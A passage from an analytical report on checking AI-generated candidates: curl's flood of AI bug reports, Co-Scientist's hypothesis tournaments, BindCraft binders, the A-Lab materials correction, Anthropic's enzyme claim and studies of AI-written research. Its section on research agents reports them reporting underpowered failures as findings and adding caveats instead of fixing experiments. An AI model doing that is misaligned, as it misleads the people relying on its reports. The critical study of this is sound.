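A reproducer can be bogus. According to Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week* (19 September 2025), two reports that week came with demonstration code that did not use curl at all. Such code could crash even if curl had no bug, so someone still has to check that a reproducer tests curl itself.

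### Better reports, and more of them

Stenberg said in RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* that reports were getting longer and worse in early 2026. The project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January, as he had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and the slop then largely disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes far more reports than before, most of them careful.

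In one week of April, the curl team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to *Daniel's week* (11 April 2026). By late May, more than one report was arriving every day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). Twelve confirmed flaws, already a record, were waiting to be announced with the next release, and by 12 June there were eighteen (*Daniel's week*, 12 June 2026). By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, according to Stenberg, as many as people had found through the bug bounty in about six years.

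The large number of reports seems to have come from many people trying different tools on the same code, rather than from any single model. The first scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos found only one flaw, of low severity. A security engineer working with OpenAI spent a week on the code in June and reported 22 issues. The team soon treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

Once the team has checked a report, a correct one takes more work than a false one. The team can close a false report immediately, but if the flaw is real, it also has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out which version introduced the fault, and publish an advisory for users. A reproducer mainly helps the team confirm the flaw and test the patch faster. The cost formula leaves out the work that follows confirmation because it treats a correct candidate as the end of the job. As with OpenAI's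 mathematical manuscripts, even correct work can overwhelm the people who receive it. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his working hours.

### Programmes that check before they report

An organised programme can do some of the checking before a maintainer sees anything. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams' AI systems searched real software, including curl, for flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, so they could count how many each system missed. Nobody can do that with ordinary bug reports, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in curl. Stenberg expected a list of any flaws the systems had found that the organisers hadn't planted, but he was still waiting for it in October 2025.

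Stenberg has published detailed results for another programme, OSS-Scanner, which Anthropic runs to search important open-source projects for security flaws. curl joined in late October 2026. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all with reproducers and many with suggested patches. The developers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
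| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real faults, but only 11% were security flaws. A reproducer can prove that a fault occurs without showing that it would harm anyone. Stenberg says AI tools often find combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, or faults so obvious that any developer using curl would notice them immediately.

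The 11% was below the 2026 average for reports to curl, and the share of ordinary bugs, 80%, was well above the usual 43%. This comparison makes the scanner's results look a little worse than they were, because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a security flaw.

The change suggested in the completely wrong finding would have created the very flaw it described. Some of the other patches were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes took human effort. Eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about the programme on 18 November. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings continued to be so trivial.

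### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

In May 2025 Stenberg began requiring reporters to say whether they had used AI, as Willison recorded at the time. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to prove that a person understood the report. Reporters who admitted using AI therefore had more work to do than those who lied about it. The answers would also be of little use to the team now, because Stenberg wrote in October 2026 that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

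He also began to ban people who sent slop, and HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report. Both penalties are weak because anyone can open a new account. If curl accepted reports only from people with a good record, it would shut out genuine newcomers, whose accounts look the same as a banned user's new one.

A public list of bad reports may have deterred some people, but it also nearly deterred Rogers. He could see the bugs in the code, but worried about the tiny chance that he was wrong and would end up in what he called the "hall of shame". Rogers had 15 years' experience in security, and a student who had found a first real bug would have had more reason to keep quiet.

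Some people suggested charging a fee that curl would refund if the report proved genuine. With a $50 fee, the reporter in the earlier example would need a 4.4% chance of being right to break even, up from about 0.1%. A reporter who was 90% sure would lose only $5 in fees on average, but would still need $50 to spare. Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one.

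It is hard to tell how much ending the rewards helped. When someone asked why reports had improved in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", but the project had stopped paying rewards only weeks earlier. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent slop while better tools brought in others, and the published counts can't separate these effects. Even without rewards, reports in May arrived at twice the 2025 rate.

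Honest reporters could no longer earn about $1,100 for reporting a real flaw, and Stenberg accepted that some skilled professionals might stop looking. Rogers still supported the decision to end the bounty, according to Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*. Stenberg noted in *Daniel's week* (13 March 2026) that no reporter had yet questioned the lack of payment.

Asking for a reproducer seems fairer than these remedies because it tests the claim instead of the person. Writing one used to be a serious obstacle for beginners who could see a fault but didn't know how to trigger it. Stenberg says AI has reduced this work to "just a prompt or two". His guide also asks reporters to suggest a patch and to explain the problem in a short opening paragraph they write themselves. He argues that anyone who can't write that paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.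 These are recommendations, so a newcomer with a real finding but no patch can still report it.

The project also tried to protect the team's time by accepting no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg called this possibly its best decision in a long while. The maintainers recovered their enthusiasm and worked on features they had neglected, but anyone who found a flaw that month had to wait until August to report it.

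Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker. Over 90% of recent submissions fall below the "high" level, so most newcomers now make their first report in public, where anyone can see their mistakes. Attackers can also read about these flaws before a release fixes them. Stenberg accepts that risk for less serious flaws because outsiders can now help assess and fix them. He doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work.

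## Laboratory science: hypotheses, proteins and materials

Testing a suggested cancer drug takes a biologist much longer than the minute or less a curl developer needs to run a reproducer. The biologist has to obtain the drug, grow cells, expose them to it for several days and repeat the test to allow for chance. Generators can propose far more drugs, proteins and materials than any laboratory can test, so researchers first screen the proposals with checks that take less work than the experiment.

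### Filtering before the experiment

Suppose a model designs 10,000 proteins to attach to a virus, and only ten of them would. A laboratory that picked designs at random would need about 1,000 tests for each success. If a computer program screens the designs first, accepting half of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, it passes five good designs and about 500 bad ones. The laboratory then needs only about 100 tests per success. As with any series of checks, the ratio of good to bad candidates improves by a factor of a/b, which here is 50%/5%, or ten.

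The program also throws away half of the good designs. This matters little here, because the model can produce another 10,000 designs for much less than the experiments cost. Rejecting half of the good software patches would be a serious fault in a check if the agent had only one attempt at each patch.

A greater danger is that nobody notices when the filter rejects good designs. The laboratory tests only the designs that pass, so its experiments can reveal only false passes. If the filter rejects a whole class of working designs, researchers won't find out unless they also test some rejects, most of which will fail.

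### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses a language model as the filter. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0, each with its own instructions. A run goes roughly as follows.

1. A scientist writes a research goal, with any constraints, such as a list of available drugs.
2. A Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
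3. A Reflection agent reviews them. A quick review discards obvious failures, a fuller one searches for relevant papers, and a "deep verification" review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and judges each separately.
4. A Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time. For the highest-ranked ones, it first simulates a debate of several turns.
5. An Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the best ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
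6. A Meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep recurring, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the run ends, when the scientist receives a ranked list and an overview.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. In the standard Elo system, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

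1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. After a match, the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if the win was unexpected. With a typical step size of 32, a hypothesis rated 1200 gains 16 points by beating another rated 1200 and 24 by beating one rated 1400.

Gemini judges the matches in Co-Scientist's tournament, whereas the result of a chess game is determined by the rules. A lead of 200 points therefore means only that Gemini would be expected to pick the higher-rated hypothesis about three times out of four. The tournament produces a winner even if every hypothesis is wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that debates, tournaments and reviewer agents all amount to one model grading another.

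### Does a higher rating mean a better hypothesis?

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose throughout the run. Gottweis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that quality improved, though they note that the rating is "not based on independent ground truth". The agents also receive summaries of what won and lost earlier debates, so the ratings may have risen partly because the agents got better at producing hypotheses that the judge rates highly, even if the hypotheses were no better.

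Some of their other tests had known answers. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, they measured how often the Reflection agent scored a correct answer above a wrong one. Using a small Gemini model, the agent did so 64% of the time without a search tool and 65% with one, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weak filter, but it would still be of some use before an expensive experiment.

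Search made much more difference to judgements of novelty, because the model could not reliably tell from memory that an idea had already been published. When the agent rated published ideas, it gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without search and 2.38 with it.

Experts also compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary language models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, so with only 11 goals this is slight evidence that Co-Scientist is better. Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

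### From 78,000 possibilities to one new drug candidate

Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence. For one study, the team gave Co-Scientist 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, about 78,000 possible pairs, and asked which drugs might treat cancers they were not developed for. The laboratory tests were on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

Cancer specialists chose five of the 30 highest-ranked suggestions to test, favouring drugs that act on several processes involved in the disease and its relapse. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. The most potent, binimetinib, halved survival at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of four leukaemia cell lines, but took much higher concentrations to do so in cells without leukaemia.

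Binimetinib also shows the limits of testing a drug on cells in a dish. In an earlier trial, it had limited effect on patients whose leukaemia had a particular mutation and had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested trying it on newly diagnosed patients instead. It may work better for them, but the cell tests can't show whether it will.

The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table gives the concentration that halved cell survival, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

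| Cell line | Kind of cell | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells. But it took about five times as much of the drug to affect HL-60 as the control cells, and about ten times as much to affect MOLM-13. For leukaemias like these, a dose that killed the cancer would probably harm healthy cells first.

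The two failures may also be less certain than they look. The results shown for them come from MOLM-13, the cell line on which KIRA6 did worst, so a test on those cells alone could have missed KIRA6 too.

The team also tested seven drug combinations on two cell lines. In MOLM-13, five combinations worked better than the drugs' separate effects would predict. Three did in KG-1a, and only two did in both lines.

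These results depend on the experts as well as the system. A clinician wrote the prompt for the leukaemia study in less than an hour, and reviewing the final list took about three hours, which is very little time for a useful shortlist. However, the study did not include a comparable set of drugs that experts had picked without Co-Scientist, or that Co-Scientist had ranked low, so three successes out of five can't show how much the ranking contributed. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends claiming only that the system, with expert guidance, generated candidates that experiments on cells supported.

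A study of liver scarring, published in *Advanced Science* in 2025, used a closer model of the body called organoids, which are small clumps of human tissue that behave somewhat like an organ. Experts selected Co-Scientist's three top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval for treating a cancer.

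### The gene-transfer hypothesis

Co-Scientist's best-known result is an answer its users already had. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI travels in a protein shell like that of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The team wanted to explain how the same cf-PICI could get into so many species when a phage can usually infect only a few.

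The team had found the answer by experiment but had not published it. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs combine with the tails of many different phages. The tail is the part that attaches to a bacterium, so a new tail gives access to a new species. The hypothesis matched the team's experimental results. The experiments and the account of the AI test appeared in the journal *Cell* in 2025.

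Critics have questioned how much of this answer the system had to work out itself. The same laboratory had already reported in 2023 that these elements spread by taking tails from phages, and the only remaining step was to propose that the tails come from phages of different species. Co-Scientist searches published papers, so most of the argument was available to it.

The experiments had independently established that the hypothesis is true, so the criticism affects only what the test shows about Co-Scientist. The system could not have copied the final step, because the paper describing it did not yet exist, but connecting that step to published findings is a smaller achievement than working out the mechanism from nothing. The connection may still be valuable if researchers who know the same papers have not made it.

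### Designing a protein that binds

A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus or a cancer cell. Antibodies are natural binders. BindCraft, a design program from 2025, creates new binders using AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

1. The user selects the target, the part of its surface to aim for and a range of lengths for the binder.
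2. BindCraft begins with a random sequence. A version of AlphaFold2 that handles groups of proteins predicts how the sequence would fold and attach to the target.
3. BindCraft works out which changes to the sequence would make AlphaFold2 more confident that the two fit together, makes them, and repeats the prediction many times.
4. Another model rewrites the parts of the binder that don't touch the target, so that cells can produce the protein more easily and it dissolves in water.
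5. A different version of AlphaFold2, which never saw groups of proteins in training, predicts the structure again. Filters discard designs with low confidence, too few contacts with the target or no stable shape.
6. A laboratory produces the remaining proteins and measures whether they bind.

Protein designers call steps 2 and 3 "hallucination", a term that here doesn't refer to false statements. The procedure searches for sequences that score well with a predictor, AlphaFold2. As with other searches against a proxy, the resulting sequence may suit the predictor better than it suits the target.

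BindCraft's default filters are meant to catch this. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, a design must score above 0.5 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1. The binder's position in the new prediction must be within 6 ångströms of its original one, which is about four times the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The second version of AlphaFold2 provides a partly independent check because it was trained on different data, but the two versions are closely related and may share mistakes.

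*Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* raises the same concern about comparisons between design methods. Hallucination methods have so far done better than models that generate binders directly. One proposed explanation is that the same kind of predictor is often used both to guide the search and to filter the results, so a design optimised to score well on AlphaFold will tend to pass a filter based on AlphaFold.

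Pass rates on a computer filter also depend heavily on the threshold the designer sets. *AlphaDesign*, which describes another program based on AlphaFold, reports that 39.1% of short binders met the standard criteria but only 6% met a stricter set, and neither figure is a laboratory success rate.

### Hit rates, and what a hit leaves open

Designed proteins can fail before anyone can measure their binding. Bacteria may produce them as insoluble lumps, copies may clump together, or the chain may never fold into a stable shape. *Identifying well-folded de novo proteins* (2022) gives average success rates of 0.01% to 2.5% for strong binders in earlier work, where laboratories screened thousands of designs at a time. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023) reports that filtering designs with AlphaFold2 or a similar model raised success rates almost tenfold.

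*Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* cites BindCraft's developers, who report that 10% to 100% of designs succeeded in the laboratory, depending on the target. The coverage formula shows how a higher success rate reduces the number of designs a laboratory must test for a 90% chance of at least one hit.

| Share of tested designs that bind | Designs to test |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 23,000 |
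| 1% | 230 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 50% | 4 |

Only a laboratory with equipment for mass screening can do the work at the top of the table, while a student could do the work at the bottom in a few weeks. The calculation assumes that designs succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic if they all rely on the same wrong prediction about the target.

Hit rates for single targets can be unreliable because laboratories often test only a handful of designs. If all five designs for a target bind, the hit rate is 100%, but a method with a true success rate of 55% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

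A hit also depends on the concentration in the test. Chemists describe the strength of binding by the dissociation constant, K, the concentration of binder at which half of the target molecules have a binder attached. When there is much more binder than target, the share of the target that is occupied at concentration C is

C / (C + K)

Suppose a binder has a dissociation constant, K, of 1 micromolar. In a laboratory test at 10 micromolar, it will occupy 10/11 of the target, or 91%, which is a clear hit. If only 0.01 micromolar reaches the diseased tissue in a patient, the same binder will occupy about 1% of the target and probably do nothing.

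Even a strong binder may attach to a part of the target where it has no effect on the disease. It may also attach to healthy proteins, provoke an immune reaction or break down in the blood within minutes. A binding test against one purified target would not reveal any of these problems. Desirable properties can also conflict. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* describes designed binders for the virus that causes COVID-19, in which attaching to the target conflicts with avoiding attachment to other copies of the binder.

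A hit therefore justifies starting the tests that drug developers run on any promising molecule. BindCraft makes hits much easier to find but does not shorten the later tests.

### The A-Lab: 41 new materials in 17 days

Researchers largely trusted the experiments used to test proposals from Co-Scientist and BindCraft, and worried about the steps before them. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California showed that the experiment can be the least reliable step.

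Google DeepMind had just predicted 2.2 million new stable crystals, and the A-Lab used robots to test whether such materials could be made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab worked.

The team chose target compounds that a database had predicted to be stable. Models trained on more than 33,000 published recipes suggested which powders to mix and what temperature to heat them to. Robots then weighed, mixed, heated and ground the powders, and put the product into an X-ray machine. Software identified the compounds in each sample. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the results to suggest a better recipe.

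The A-Lab attempted fewer than 60 targets in 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 1,800 years to attempt 2.2 million.

The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* claimed 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets, a 71% success rate. Two more followed after people intervened, bringing the total to 43.

The claim depended on the X-ray check. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. To identify a sample, an analyst proposes a crystal structure, calculates the pattern it should produce and adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated pattern resembles the measured one. The A-Lab had automated this procedure, which is called *Rietveld refinement*.

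### What the X-ray check missed

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, began criticising the analysis in public soon after publication. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a full review. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

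Their most common objection concerns disorder. Table salt contains sodium and chlorine atoms in a regular pattern. If a chemist replaces some of the sodium with potassium, the potassium atoms occupy sodium positions at random, forming a mixture that chemists have long known how to make. A crystal in which every potassium atom has a fixed place is much easier to model on a computer, so a database of predictions may list that ordered version as a separate, undiscovered material. Making it would be a discovery only if the atoms actually occupied those fixed places.

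For example, the database predicted that Mg₃NiO₄ would be a crystal with magnesium and nickel atoms in fixed positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The sample had no such peak, and its atomic spacing was close to that of a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. In such a mixture, the spacing varies in proportion to the ingredients, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The sample's spacing was 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel oxide, and a mixture with the formula Mg₃NiO₄ would contain 25%. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the sample was an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for years.

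They found at least one fault in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper counted as full successes, and more than one fault in some of those analyses.

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
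| A standard database already contained the compound | 3 |

Five of the compounds were relatives of the pigment Naples yellow. For some of these, better software might not have helped, because the ordered and disordered versions give almost the same X-ray pattern. X-rays scatter from an atom's electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51. Telling the two versions apart would require a different kind of measurement.

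The A-Lab's software checked for evidence that the target was present but didn't adequately test whether known materials could explain the same pattern. Such a check will almost always accept a known material whose pattern is nearly identical to the target's, and repeating the measurement can't help. Each false pass also ended the search for a better recipe, because the system counted it as a success.

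Leeman and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed the measurements from published graphs. They do not claim that their alternative fits are definitive.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, had replied to Palgrave's early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data to support the results and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do. That is a fair defence of the robots, but it doesn't support the claim to have found 41 new compounds. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told the magazine that the approach deserved publication in a leading journal but still needed a knowledgeable person to determine what the laboratory had made.

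In January 2026, more than two years after publication, *Nature* printed a correction. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science, and the word no longer appears in the title. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 claimed successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%. Reviewers examined the new analysis.

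In the manual analysis, the team checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the pattern, a check the critics had found missing. In all 36 cases, they found a satisfactory fit only when they included the target.

The correction and the critique are partly compatible. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material, so they could both be right about the same sample. Under the corrected definition, at least 90% of the samples that the software accepted contained the target, which is respectable for an automatic check. The software had little value as a check for new materials, and the paper no longer presents it as one. The two groups still disagree about some samples, especially those where Leeman and colleagues thought the fit was too poor to support any conclusion.

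The A-Lab never obtained 17 of its targets. The team traced three of these failures to probable errors in the calculations that had predicted the materials would be stable, so in those cases the experiment probably exposed a mistake by the generator.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how Claude searched DNA data for unusual enzymes with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR as a strange series of repeats in bacterial DNA. It is a bacterial defence system, which they later turned into a tool for editing genes.

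In a 21-hour search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, about 950 Claude agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes. The agents narrowed these down to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20, and wrote a report on each, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. In one system, found mainly in phages, a reverse transcriptase gene sat beside a series of short DNA repeats and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

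Anthropic's scientists then built the system in the laboratory and found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. This supports the idea that the repeats have a function, but nobody yet knows what it is. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* notes that other scientists had not reviewed the results. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might turn out to be a new way of editing genes, which the RNA experiment is far from showing.

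Earlier studies had already identified the system's reverse transcriptase, and Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed even that, saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his account five days after Anthropic's post.

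If he is right, his team found the system first, but Claude may still have found it independently. Talking to a model does not in itself change the model, so the team's findings could have influenced the agents only if Anthropic had used the conversations in later training or the agents had some other access to them. Anthropic says the agents searched public DNA data and chose their own leads, which is compatible with an independent discovery. Other researchers could search the same data, and Amodei said that a group at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system.

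The agents' records alone can't settle this. They may show that an agent noticed the repeats in the data, but not whether something in its training had made it more likely to find them interesting. Mathematicians had the same difficulty with proofs that resembled earlier work. Laboratory tests can't settle it either, because the repeats produce the same RNAs regardless of who noticed them first.

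In the gene-transfer test, a match with unpublished results counted in Co-Scientist's favour because Co-Scientist had not seen them. The Copenhagen team says that Claude had seen theirs, so a match is much weaker evidence of discovery. A useful test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the team's first conversation with Claude. If that model also put the system among its 20 leads, the conversations could not be the reason. A failure to do so would be harder to interpret, because an older model might simply be worse at the search.

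## Research and product ideas: candidates with no quick test

A research idea can take months to carry out, and a new product can take years to go on sale. Until then, the only check is usually somebody's opinion of a written description. Models can produce thousands of these descriptions, so it matters a great deal how well those opinions predict what happens later.

### Rating research ideas on paper

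*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics, including mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. Each specialist received $300 for one idea, and the five with the best ideas received a $1,000 bonus.

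For each topic, the agent looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. It ranked these in a tournament like Co-Scientist's, with Claude as the judge. To test Claude in this role, Si and colleagues had shown it pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected. Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

The specialists and the agent filled in the same template, and a model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to identify the agent's proposals did no better than chance. 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each proposal came from. They rated the agent's ideas significantly more novel than the specialists' and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm the difference in feasibility.

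### Rating the same ideas after the work

In a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 from specialists and 24 from the agent. Participants chose topics they knew, and each received a random idea on one of them without learning its source. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know the sources, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

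The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | Specialists' ideas, before | Specialists' ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas averaged higher than the specialists' ideas on all four measures before the work, but lower afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on each measure.

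This doesn't prove that the specialists' ideas were better. Their ideas scored significantly higher on most measures when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately. But the four or five reviews of one project are not independent evidence, so counting them separately makes the result look more certain than it is. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the differences in the final scores was statistically significant.

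The written reviews help explain the fall. Reviewers who read only a proposal often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that otherwise there might be no paper. Reviewers who saw results could tell whether the method had beaten a simple alternative, and also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs.

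Some of the agent's proposals also promised more than was practical. One planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which impressed the first reviewers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human raters. Researchers made this substitution in six of the agent's ideas and none of the specialists'. Leaving those six out did not change the main result.

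The study has other limits. All the ideas concerned prompting, which is quick to test compared with most research, and the agent used a model from 2024. Participants also spent less time on the agent's ideas, averaging 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. That may have hurt the results for the agent's ideas, though reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups.

### What the fall says about ratings

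A proposal's rating is a proxy for the quality of the resulting research. Random differences between reviewers are unlikely to have moved the average of 24 ideas by one to two points out of 10, because nobody had selected those ideas for their high ratings. It seems more likely that the first reviewers shared a bias in favour of the agent's proposals, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not have removed it.

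The early ratings were not much better at predicting how individual ideas would score after the work was done. In most comparisons, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated. For excitement about the agent's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative.

The agent's tournament may have contributed to the bias. Each specialist submitted one idea, but the agent submitted the winners from about 200 ideas on each topic. As with any search against a proxy, some winners probably looked better on paper than they were in practice.

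The later ratings are also opinions. They are better informed because the reviewers had experimental results, but they can't show whether other researchers will find the methods useful.

### Agents that carry out the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reversed the roles, with people supplying the questions and agents doing the work. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 of model use, credit for graphics processors and web access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

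The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to arbitrary choices of data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The agents' first ideas closely resembled the directions the authors had taken, so the ideas were not the main problem. But the agents tested them on small datasets, some artificial, then dropped them and reported the failures as findings. A test too small to detect an effect can make a good idea look bad.

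The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the authors later found and, over dozens of rounds, did not recommend acceptance. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Correctly rejecting a candidate doesn't help much if the generator can't produce a better one.

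The study covered only two questions, too few to give a success rate. The authors knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's setup probably didn't cause them. They plan to test more papers and newer models.

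Anonymous peer review would avoid the authors' bias, but its results depend heavily on chance. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only the acceptances.

### Product ideas and purchase intent

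Companies often test product ideas by asking potential customers whether they would buy the product. *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) used this check to compare ideas from GPT-4 with those from students at an elite university. Some of the same researchers later published a fuller analysis, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026).

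In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 50 MBA students proposed physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers picked 200 of these proposals at random and had GPT-4 write 100 ideas from the students' instructions and another 100 with six successful ideas from earlier classes as examples. About 20 college-age people rated each idea on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" (counted as 0%) to "definitely would purchase" (counted as 100%).

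The average was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.8% for GPT-4's (46.4% in the later paper) and 49.3% for GPT-4's when it was given examples. GPT-4's advantage was greater among the 40 highest-rated ideas, of which it produced 35.

Better writing doesn't seem to explain why GPT-4's ideas scored higher on purchase intent than the students'. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, purchase intent barely changed. Another group of raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students'.

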